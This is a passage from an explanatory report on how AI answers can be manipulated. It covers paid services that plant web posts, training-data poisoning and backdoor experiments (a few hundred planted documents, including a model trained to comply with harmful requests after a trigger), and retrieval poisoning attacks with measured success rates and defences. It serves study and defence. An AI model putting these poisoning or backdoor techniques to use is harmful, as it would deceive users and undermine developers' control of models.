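| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | 0.73* |

Pages that looked like evidence did better, but polish and repetition did not help. The effects on citation are small in absolute terms. ChatGPT cited about 2.4 per cent of the retrieved pages in the sample, and odds 1.71 times as high correspond to a citation rate of about 4 per cent.

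Some of this contradicts Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that making a page more fluent raised its share of the answer from 19.3 to 24.7 per cent. They rewrote the same page, whereas Guerra and colleagues compared different pages. Guerra's fluent pages may have been a different kind of page, such as essays where the question called for a table of match results. The regression shows associations, so it doesn't show what would happen if an owner changed a page. It also covers only ChatGPT, and every question had relevant pages, so none of them involved a true data void.

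Pages that made clear who was behind them were slightly less likely to be retrieved, which is evidence against the idea that the systems reward trustworthy sources. The features that did help are easy to fake. For example, a made-up percentage looks like a real statistic, and on a sparsely documented topic there may be no second page to check it against. Guerra and colleagues later used five of the features in their own planted pages.

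### A market with advertised prices

Liu and colleagues surveyed providers between January 2025 and March 2026 and found 13 companies selling services that explicitly promised visibility in AI answers, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Those that disclosed client numbers claimed between "5+" and "800+". The cheapest advertised plans started at $280 a year in the Chinese market and $29 a month in the English-language market, and the most expensive entry prices were $1,130 and $2,500 a month.

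Most of the providers offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content. A smaller group also offered to place posts across several websites; the paper's text lists three such providers, and its table lists six. These are advertising claims, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether clients got what they paid for. A $2,500 monthly subscription also suggests ongoing work rather than planting a single page. Clients presumably want to keep being recommended for a type of product, against competitors who may have hired a provider too.

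To test one such service, the researchers invented an imaging technique, "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography". They first checked ten AI search services and three web search engines and found essentially nothing on it. Posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication, they then bought a vendor's cheapest option for $14. The vendor confirmed payment at 18:16 and by 18:44 had published 13 public posts on five websites. At 19:44, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented terms that the researchers had supplied so they could trace the text.

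The vendor used existing accounts whose visible histories showed earlier posts for unrelated lines of business, so the $14 also bought access to accounts that somebody had already built up. This helps explain the low price, because the vendor spreads the cost of its accounts over many clients.

This is one purchase from one vendor, on one topic, with one confirmed chatbot citation. It proves that the whole chain from payment to answer can work, but not how often it does. The topic was also the easiest kind, since nobody else had written about PedoSAT. The purchase doesn't show whether $14 would help an accountant or a brand of running shoes get recommended. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments in which they wrote and published the posts themselves, and these give a broader picture of how services respond.

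Some firms avoid competition by dividing a crowded market into niches. The marketing company First Page Sage has roughly 70 web pages meant to convince AI systems that it leads in various industries, from aviation to electrical contracting, according to the Medill Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University. One AI answer ranked it first among SEO agencies for cybersecurity firms and linked to the company's own analysis of why it beats its rivals. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, said AI platforms trust such a page if it uses good criteria and "seems a little scientific". Few other agencies are likely to have published a ranking of agencies for electrical contractors, though many compete to be considered the best overall.

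Bailyn adds that ranking in Google's top five results helps secure the position, so the approach still depends on ordinary search rankings. A high ranking is easier to reach for a narrow phrase. Demand Media's software searched for such phrases, and First Page Sage seems to create them by adding an industry to the question.

### Google's rules on manipulating AI answers

Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. They define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems into featuring content prominently. Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates the AI wording to 15 May 2026 and presents it as a clarification that the existing policies apply to all of Search. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners on appearing in AI features. In the guide, Google also dismisses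 some common GEO advice.

Google's policies explicitly forbid the old techniques, including keyword stuffing, hidden text and links bought or sold to influence rankings. Paid links are acceptable if the site labels them in its code so that they pass on no ranking credit. Google also prohibits scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. This rule covers AI answers too, so a site breaks it by making a separate page for every way someone might phrase a question, if the main purpose is to influence rankings or AI responses.

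Google's guide is milder about paid mentions. It says that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because Google's AI features rely on the same quality ranking and spam blocking as the rest of Search. The guide gives no measurements to support this claim.

Google enforces its rules with automated systems, including one called SpamBrain, and human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or be removed from the results. Since April 2026, Google may also penalise a site manually based on reports from the public, but a page that five people see each month may never be reported. Google's engineers described much the same problem in 2007, when they explained why rare phrases had been a low priority.

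Several of the specific rules also depend on volume. Software can detect a pattern in 70 near-identical pages or in 13 posts that go up within 28 minutes, but not in a single careful page about Ulvexa. Google's general definition would cover that page if Google knew why the seller wrote it, but the page doesn't have to reveal the reason. Liu and colleagues similarly note that in paid campaigns, an answer shows the address of the cited page but not who paid for the page or who controls the account.

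Google's policies govern only Google Search, so its penalties would not have affected Doubao's answer about PedoSAT. Microsoft's guidelines for Bing forbid planting instructions for its language models in web pages. A chatbot that gets its results from a search company benefits from whatever filtering that company does.

### Where honest optimization ends

Much of what these firms sell is legitimate. A bakery that puts its opening hours in readable text is optimizing its site, and so is a museum that adds dates and references to its pages. Google encourages this and advises site owners to publish what they know firsthand instead of repeating others. On a sparsely documented topic, each new firsthand page helps the site and also adds an honest source.

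Martinez proposes judging a change to a page by four tests. The facts and their qualifications must stay true. Any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform readers and contain no hidden commands for the model. It should disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. These tests allow someone to add a genuine source to an article but rule out a seller's invented testimonial, however well written.

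Methods from the research literature can also add unsupported claims to a page. In one example, Aggarwal and colleagues' method of adding statistics inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots. The method did not require such figures to be true. When Kong and colleagues applied it to their 80 fictional brands, an automated check flagged all 80 descriptions for numbers that the product specifications did not support. The check flagged six of the 320 descriptions produced by the other four methods. A shop owner who asked a language model to "add statistics" could deceive customers unintentionally.

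First Page Sage's pages are harder to classify. They appear on the company's own website, so a reader who follows the link can see who is praising whom, but the AI answer had already presented the ranking as a finding. When a small firm's own site is the only source for claims about its product, it may be impossible to tell whether the evidence is open to checking.

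## Training experiments on how many planted documents change a model

Paid links, content farms and rewritten pages depend on the system running a search when someone asks a question. Text planted in training data changes the model itself, so it can also affect answers that involve no search. According to the cost model, an attacker who plants such text has to outnumber the honest documents about one claim, and the size of the rest of the training data hardly matters. Experiments strongly support the prediction about size, but researchers have done much less to test whether the attacker has to outnumber the honest documents.

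### 250 documents at every size

In the largest test so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in its training text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They were normally trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents, each run three times.

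The planted documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a set phrase, the trigger, is present. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. Each document began like an ordinary text, then gave the trigger and continued with several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

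With 250 planted documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Charts in the account published by Anthropic, a partner in the study, suggest that 100 was nearly enough. The output of the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models began to change after they had read roughly 100 to 125 planted documents.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If an attack needed a fixed share of the training text, one that worked on the smallest model with 250 documents would need about 5,400 on the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that attacks did need a fixed share. In one 2024 experiment, planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, which for the largest model here would be about 155,000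 documents of the same length.

### Why the count mattered and the share did not

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the planted documents, but also learn more from each example. The two effects could cancel out. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

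A second series of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. They varied the share of planted texts from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate, here the percentage of triggered prompts that made the model switch, depended mainly on how many planted texts the model had been trained on.

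They also planted the same material at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary text. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. In all three cases the model had learned the backdoor well after four batches made up entirely of planted text, so four times as much earlier training had not made it harder to change.

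Four such batches hold about 4,100 texts, many more than 250. Souly and colleagues found that planted texts were less effective when many of them shared a batch, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered through the training data, where each one has more effect.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but the number of planted examples needed clearly grows far more slowly than the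 set.

### What later training removed

Developers usually keep training a model after any given document has appeared in its training data. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had spread the planted texts through the earlier batches, though they could not explain this dependence. In Llama, training on 100,000 more clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

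Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster than training on clean text. The researchers wrote questions in German with answers in English, as a stand-in for developers' safety training for chatbots. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in a poisoned GPT-3.5 to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The 1,700 clean batches contained about 1.7 million texts. The two treatments also differed in training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a document's relevance to the behaviour matters much more than its mere presence in the collection.

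Souly and colleagues did not show that any of their backdoors would survive a developer's full training process. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the number of planted documents needed stays constant for models larger than the study's, or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. Current leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and their training after the first stage is far more extensive than in the study.

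### The trigger as a data void

Like Ulvexa, the invented food supplement, the trigger in these experiments appears almost nowhere in the training text outside the planted documents, so no clean document shows the model how to continue after it. In the cost model's terms, *n* was zero for all 72 models. The larger models were trained on many more clean documents, but none that competed with the planted ones. This would explain why the effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text.

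That reading is an inference, because Souly and colleagues never varied the amount of honest text about the trigger. Even in the Llama experiment, they added one refusal of a harmful request for every planted example of compliance. The data they increased a hundredfold were ordinary questions and answers unrelated to harmful requests. Their results therefore don't establish that 250 documents could make a model deny that Paris is the capital of France, which very many training documents state or imply.

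The inference is more worrying for sparsely documented topics. A village with three directory entries resembles the trigger much more than it resembles Paris, especially if none of the entries is relevant to the planted claim. A larger training collection would protect against such a claim only if it contained more documents about the village.

The comparison is limited because teaching a model to produce gibberish may be easier or harder than teaching it a believable false history. The trigger also has to appear in the user's prompt, but this matters little for an invented product because customers will type its name anyway.

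### How many documents a model needs to learn a fact

The cost model predicts that one planted document should be enough when there are no honest documents, but the experiments needed more than 100. Each training text changes a language model only slightly, so the model may never learn to reproduce a claim that appears only once or twice, whether true or false.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues had already shown in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that, for ordinary facts, a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when more of its training documents were relevant to the question. Models have become much better since then, but Shah and Kathrotia report in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that larger scale improved average performance while failures on rarely mentioned facts persisted.

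A model that has read little about a village has little prior knowledge to contradict a false story, but it also learns little from a few planted documents. Training may therefore require a minimum number of planted documents that retrieval does not, since a model can repeat a page it has just fetched without having learned anything.

Research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, also suggests that rare facts can be hard to write into a model. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues found that editing improved models' performance on rare biomedical facts but worked less well on them than on common ones. They used dedicated editing methods to improve the models' knowledge, so the result applies only indirectly to an attacker who adds text to the training data.

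### False statements against true ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came closest to the missing test by mixing true and false statements about the same facts. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold. They paired each fact with a plausible false alternative and wrote both versions in several styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries.

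When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent false, the rate was 27 to 33 per cent. At 90 or 100 per cent, it exceeded 55 per cent and reached about 64 per cent in the largest model. Roughly a quarter to a third of answers typically matched neither version.

The share of false statements clearly mattered here because it was measured among statements about the claim itself, not across the whole training collection. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the true answer apparently stayed ahead, as the cost model predicts for a language model with some prior knowledge. But the cost model also predicts a sudden change once planted documents outweigh everything else, and the change across the 52 facts was gradual. Because the amount of text was fixed, every added false statement replaced a true one, so the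 experiment can't show whether 1,000 false statements against 1,000 true ones would have the same effect as ten against ten.

Enough false statements late in training can make a model rate a false answer as more likely than the true one, even for a very well-documented fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that contained 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. Each model then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. With 500 statements per country, two small models still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases.

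These are single sentences, so 1,000 of them are far less text than 1,000 web pages. The models had trained on many honest documents about these capitals earlier, but the new text about them was entirely false. In a first round of training, true statements about Paris would be mixed in with the false ones, so the result may not mean that honest documents fail to protect a model there. Tian and Rizoiu also found that retraining on the true statements restored the correct answers.

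A changed answer did not always lead to a changed decision. The researchers asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the replies to choose one of eight cities. After false training, the rule chose the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched true training. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct choices fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, mostly because the rule chose cities that were neither correct nor planted. The later true statements restored the correct answers but did not repair the decisions.

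The paper's second case is closer to real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists over the bushfires in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu placed 100 passages of the false posts in a training text of 256,000 tokens, then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The fires were world news, so 100 passages can spread a false detail even about a famous event, at least when they make up nearly 2 per cent of a small final round of training.

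### Common facts against rare ones

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared popular and obscure topics. They formed ten pairs of topics, each from a single field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, and ranked them by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They changed one detail in texts about each topic, such as a founding year, a headquarters or a founder's name, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and answers drawn from the altered texts.

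Training on 200 false examples raised the model's error rate by 34.9 percentage points on the popular topics and 53.6 points on the obscure ones. An attacker needed about 40 per cent fewer examples to do the same damage to an obscure topic as to a popular one. The gap remained when the researchers mixed in 49 or 99 times as much clean text. However, that text came from a general Wikipedia collection and was not meant to contradict the false details.

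Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores common knowledge redundantly and ties it to many related facts. Consistent with this, models with 70 or 72 billion parameters resisted false examples better than models with 7 or 8 billion, especially on obscure topics. False examples about Nvidia also raised errors about its competitor AMD, whereas false examples about an obscure firm hardly affected answers about related firms.

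This is the most direct evidence that training makes rare topics easier to change, but it has two weaknesses. Search counts and page views measure interest in a topic, not how many documents about it were in the model's training data. The main measure was the increase in wrong answers of any kind, so some of that increase may be other errors rather than repetition of the planted detail. Those errors would not help an attacker who wants customers to hear a particular claim.

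Churina and colleagues found the opposite. Under the same exposure, models shifted more towards the false answer on concrete and frequently mentioned facts than on specialised or time-specific ones. Their facts mostly came from a list of general knowledge, so even the specialised ones probably had many documents behind them. Models may also start out more certain of popular facts than obscure ones, so their certainty has further to fall. Still, the gap Peng and colleagues found may not hold for every kind of fact and training method.

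The medical evidence also concerns a heavily documented subject. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used training collection. Their institution, NYU Langone, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm after they corrupted as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant 2,000 articles on vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. Futurism also reports that harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent.

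The Pile contains a great deal of genuine medical literature, which these articles had to compete with. They seem to have had a much smaller effect than the documents Souly and colleagues planted, even though there were eight times as many as that study needed, as one would expect if accurate text about a subject protects it. But the two studies measured different things, and the false articles covered vaccines generally instead of repeating one claim, so the comparison is consistent with the cost model but doesn't test it.

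### Preferences between well-known brands

Changing a model's preference may be easier than changing a fact it has learned, since many documents mention two companies without saying which is better. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to shift preferences between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and planted short exchanges that favoured the first name in each pair. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted exchanges did so a little more than half the time.

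The researchers set the planted text as a share of all training tokens, from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the share and the model's size give the rough amount of planted text. The table lists some of their results in order of that amount. It gives the change in percentage points against a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning, the round of training that turns a model into a chatbot.

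| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Change before tuning | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
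| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect depends mostly on the amount of planted text and hardly at all on its share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points. A similar number moved a model eleven times its size by 11.1 points, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its training data. So the pattern that Souly and colleagues found for a meaningless trigger also seems to hold for famous companies.

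This complicates the idea that the trigger is a data void, because the larger model had presumably been trained on many more honest documents about Citroën. The result still fits the cost model if few of those documents compared Citroën with Renault. A famous name would then give little protection on a question few people have written about. Graf and colleagues did not count the relevant documents, so this explanation is a guess.

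Instruction tuning on examples with no planted text removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. When the planted comments had no labels marking them as questions and answers, the two largest models shifted by only +0.1 and −0.3 points. Such labels make planted text easier to filter out. These models are very small by current standards, and the trend might not continue, but it does not suggest that a few hundred comments could make a modern chatbot recommend Citroën.

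### From a web comment to the training data

All these experimenters placed their text directly in the training data, whereas an outsider has to publish it on the web and hope that it gets there. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments posted on other people's websites are to get there. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated this by replacing existing comments in copies of crawled pages, then running the pages through the open software that produced the Dolma 3 training collection.

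The estimate multiplies the chances of passing each stage. The right-hand column shows how many comments would remain if someone tried a million random pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
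| The page passes the filter for English text | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5 per cent, so the overall rate is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

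Each attempt here is a page tried, whether or not the page has a comment section. An attacker could see which pages have one and skip the 96.6 per cent that don't. On the remaining pages, about 6,300 comments would be enough by the same arithmetic. Other obstacles raise this number. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account, and the simulation could not detect spam protection that runs on a site's own server. The filters also belong to one open collection, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

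The figure of 250 also comes from the gibberish experiment, and gibberish is the kind of text most easily lost in preparing training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, only 1.2 per cent of gibberish attacks survived this rewriting, which would raise the number of attempts needed from 190,000 to about 16 million. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of cases, because they read like ordinary sentences.

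250 documents may be too few for such claims. The comments in the survival test averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so the 26,000 tokens in the first row of the brand table equal roughly 500 comments. Getting that many into the training data would take about 400,000 attempts and would shift the smallest model by 1.8 points after tuning.

Anthropic likewise considers getting text into the training data the main obstacle for attackers, ahead of the number of documents. It notes that someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues add that attackers might more easily dominate the available text in languages with little online material. A filter that keeps only English text would discard such pages, so the risk is mainly to people who build models for those languages.

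On an empty topic, a single page may be enough to steer a system that reads it at answer time, and it can work within hours, as one of the PedoSAT posts did. Text planted for training has no effect until a developer releases a model trained on it, and by then the seller of Ulvexa may have moved on to another product. Its advantage for a patient attacker is that deleting the original page does not remove the claim from the finished model.

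## Laboratory retrieval experiments with planted and honest pages

Researchers can test retrieval without training a model. They take a fixed collection of documents and a set of questions with known answers, plant a few passages in the collection, and ask a RAG system the questions again. The attack success rate is the share of questions to which the system gives the planted answer.

The system converts the question *Q* and each passage *T* into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then scores every passage by its similarity to the question,

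*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where *f* and *g* are the programs that produce the vectors. The language model reads the *k* passages with the highest scores, usually five, and writes its answer from them. Links, publishers and dates play no part in the score.

### Five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) established the design of these experiments in *PoisonedRAG*. They used three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions (Google searches, 2.7 million Wikipedia texts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, 5.2 million Wikipedia texts) and MS-MARCO (Bing searches, 8.8 million web texts). For 100 questions from each set, they had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer and write five short texts supporting it, which they added to the collection. In one example, Tim Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI. Google's PaLM 2, answering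 from these collections, gave the planted answer to 97 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS-MARCO.

A planted text must both rank among the top *k* and lead the model to the planted answer when the model reads nothing else. Zou and colleagues tried texts that met only one of these conditions. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the top five on Natural Questions, but the system gave the planted answer just 3 per cent of the time. False texts with no special help in ranking took just under half of the top five places and still changed 69 per cent of the answers.

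Five planted texts among 2.7 million could outweigh the rest because the model saw only the top five retrieved texts. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 96 per cent of those places, so the model had almost no honest text to weigh against them. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement as a failure in its own right, because it happens before the language model writes anything. In the cost model's terms, the planted texts had filled the limit *k*, and only the language model's prior knowledge could still count against them.

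### Adding honest texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came much closer to a clean test of scarcity because they varied the number of honest texts while keeping the questions and attacks the same. They ran 13 attacks on five collections, then repeated them with five extra honest texts per target question, and again with 30. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra texts to support the correct answer.

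The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for two of the attacks. In this version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker can't examine the retriever. CorruptRAG, a later attack, is designed to make each planted text as persuasive as possible. Both attacks used five planted texts per question.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG, none added | 5 added | 30 added | CorruptRAG, none added | 5 added | 30 added |
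|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62 | 11 | 3 | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 81 | 20 | 5 | 99 | 47 | 12 |
| MS-MARCO | 81 | 30 | 8 | 96 | 66 | 44 |
| BoolQ | 65 | 35 | 11 | 91 | 48 | 18 |
| SQuAD | 91 | 21 | 4 | 96 | 65 | 33 |

Adding honest texts made both attacks less successful on every collection. On Natural Questions, five honest texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 11 per cent, a bigger reduction than six of the seven defences in the benchmark achieved on the same questions. These 500 texts enlarged the collection by less than 0.02 per cent. As in the training experiments, the size of the rest of the collection seems to matter very little.

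Much of the protection came from the number of honest texts. Honest and planted texts all opened with the target question, so the retriever had little basis for ranking one kind above the other. If it had picked five texts at random from five planted and five honest ones, half of its picks would have been planted on average. With 30 honest texts, the share would have been 14 per cent. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's actual share of the top five fell from 96 to 48 and then 19 per cent, close to what random selection would produce.

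Crowding can't explain the whole decline. With five honest texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts still filled about half of the places on Natural Questions but produced the planted answer only 11 per cent of the time. CorruptRAG's texts filled 40 per cent of the places and produced the planted answer 50 per cent of the time, so they evidently had more weight, *w*, once the model read them. The number of honest texts needed to protect an answer therefore depends on how persuasive the planted ones are.

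PoisonedRAG had a lower baseline success rate here than in the original study, partly because a weaker model wrote its texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, success on the original Natural Questions collection rose to 84 per cent. Zhang, Xin and colleagues reported this comparison only for the collection without extra honest texts, so the figures of 11 and 3 per cent may overstate how well the defence works against texts written by a stronger model.

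The honest texts were also unusually direct. A real page on a village's history is unlikely to open with the exact question a visitor asks, and it may mention the answer only in passing. Ordinary pages would probably rank lower, so it would take more of them to give the same protection. The added texts also said nearly the same thing, since one model wrote them all to support one answer. The experiment supports the prediction that honest pages make an attack harder, but it doesn't show how many independent web pages would protect as well as five of these texts.

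### When reading more helps

Even in a collection of millions of Wikipedia texts, *n*, the number of honest pages that bear on a claim, can be only one or two. Before any attack, the top five texts retrieved for most of the target questions in Natural Questions included only one that supported the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found fewer than three relevant texts for most of 50 questions from the same set.

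This limits the value of a larger *k*. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues had the model read more texts from the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks stayed about as effective because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, a larger *k* added both planted and correct texts, and most attacks did not become more effective. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) similarly describes *k* as affecting whether planted texts dominate the honest ones or compete with them.

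CorruptRAG was an exception. With five honest texts added per question, it succeeded more often as *k* grew, presumably because more of its persuasive texts reached the model. Reading more pages can therefore help the attacker if the extra pages are planted. A system asked about the history of Harrold-Oklaunion in Texas might gain only 45 weather and property listings by reading 50 pages instead of five.

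### How often one planted text is enough

In the benchmark, the attacker had five texts per question, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to work with one. Its text supports the false answer and also disputes the correct one, so the attacker has to know the correct answer in advance. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering, the version in the table above succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a single PoisonedRAG text. Adding correct texts to the collection cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's only fell to 81 per cent.

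CorruptRAG's success rate fell much further in the benchmark, to 50 per cent, even with five planted texts. The rates aren't directly comparable across studies because each measured similarity between texts differently, which affects which texts reach the model. In each study, though, honest texts protected less well against a planted text that addressed them.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) examined which planted passages changed an answer. They repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B writing the answers. One planted passage per question produced 60 planted answers on HotpotQA and 64 on Natural Questions, while five per question produced 96 and 92. For each successful attack, they then generated the answer again, keeping only one planted passage at a time.

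| Question set | Planted passages per question | Planted answers out of 100 | Cases where one passage was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 57 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 96 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 60 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 91 of 92 |

A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave nearly the same results on HotpotQA. One passage was enough in 54 of 57 cases when the attacker planted one per question, and in all 95 when the attacker planted five.

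Dahal and Xiong found that one passage is nearly always enough, but they looked only at attacks that had already worked, so their finding is compatible with five passages succeeding more often. Five passages give an attacker five chances to write a convincing one, and they also push honest passages out of the top five. Extra planted pages may therefore help mainly by displacing honest ones, and less by persuading the model through repetition.

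The counts also overstate how often the model endorsed the planted claim. Dahal and Xiong recorded a success whenever the answer contained the planted words, even if it rejected them. On HotpotQA, 17 answers contained those words before any text was planted. With one planted passage, counting only the answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to endorse the claim lowered the total from 60 to 35 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions, although some of its judgments were uncertain. The answering model therefore probably endorsed the claim about four times in ten when one passage was planted.

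The researchers also tested passages meant to produce a false answer only when combined with an honest text, for instance by supplying one false link in a chain of facts. Just seven of 311 attempts worked this way with the smaller Llama model, and none did with the larger one. Hu warned that one manipulated page can change how a model reads the others. That remains possible, but in these tests the planted passages mostly worked on their own.

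### Measuring how easily a model changes its answer

Prior knowledge should also protect an answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a way to measure this. Their susceptibility score describes how much a model's answer to a question about some person, place or thing depends on the text placed before the question. For a question *q* about an entity *e*, the score is

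χ(*q*(*e*)) = Σ *p*(*c*) × KL( *p*(*A* | *c*, *q*(*e*)) ‖ *p*(*A* | *q*(*e*)) ).

Here *c* is a passage (the "context"), *p*(*c*) is its probability, and *A* is the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score takes the divergence between the model's answer probabilities after reading *c* and its answer probabilities averaged over all the passages, then averages that divergence over the passages. This equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer.

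Suppose a model is given one of two equally likely passages, each naming a different capital for a country. If the country is invented and the model always repeats the capital it was given, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model has learned the real capital in training and gives the same answer either way, the score is 0. If it follows the passage 80 per cent of the time and names the other capital the rest of the time, the score is about 0.19. The score differs from an attack success rate because it counts any movement in the answer, including movement away from what the passage claims.

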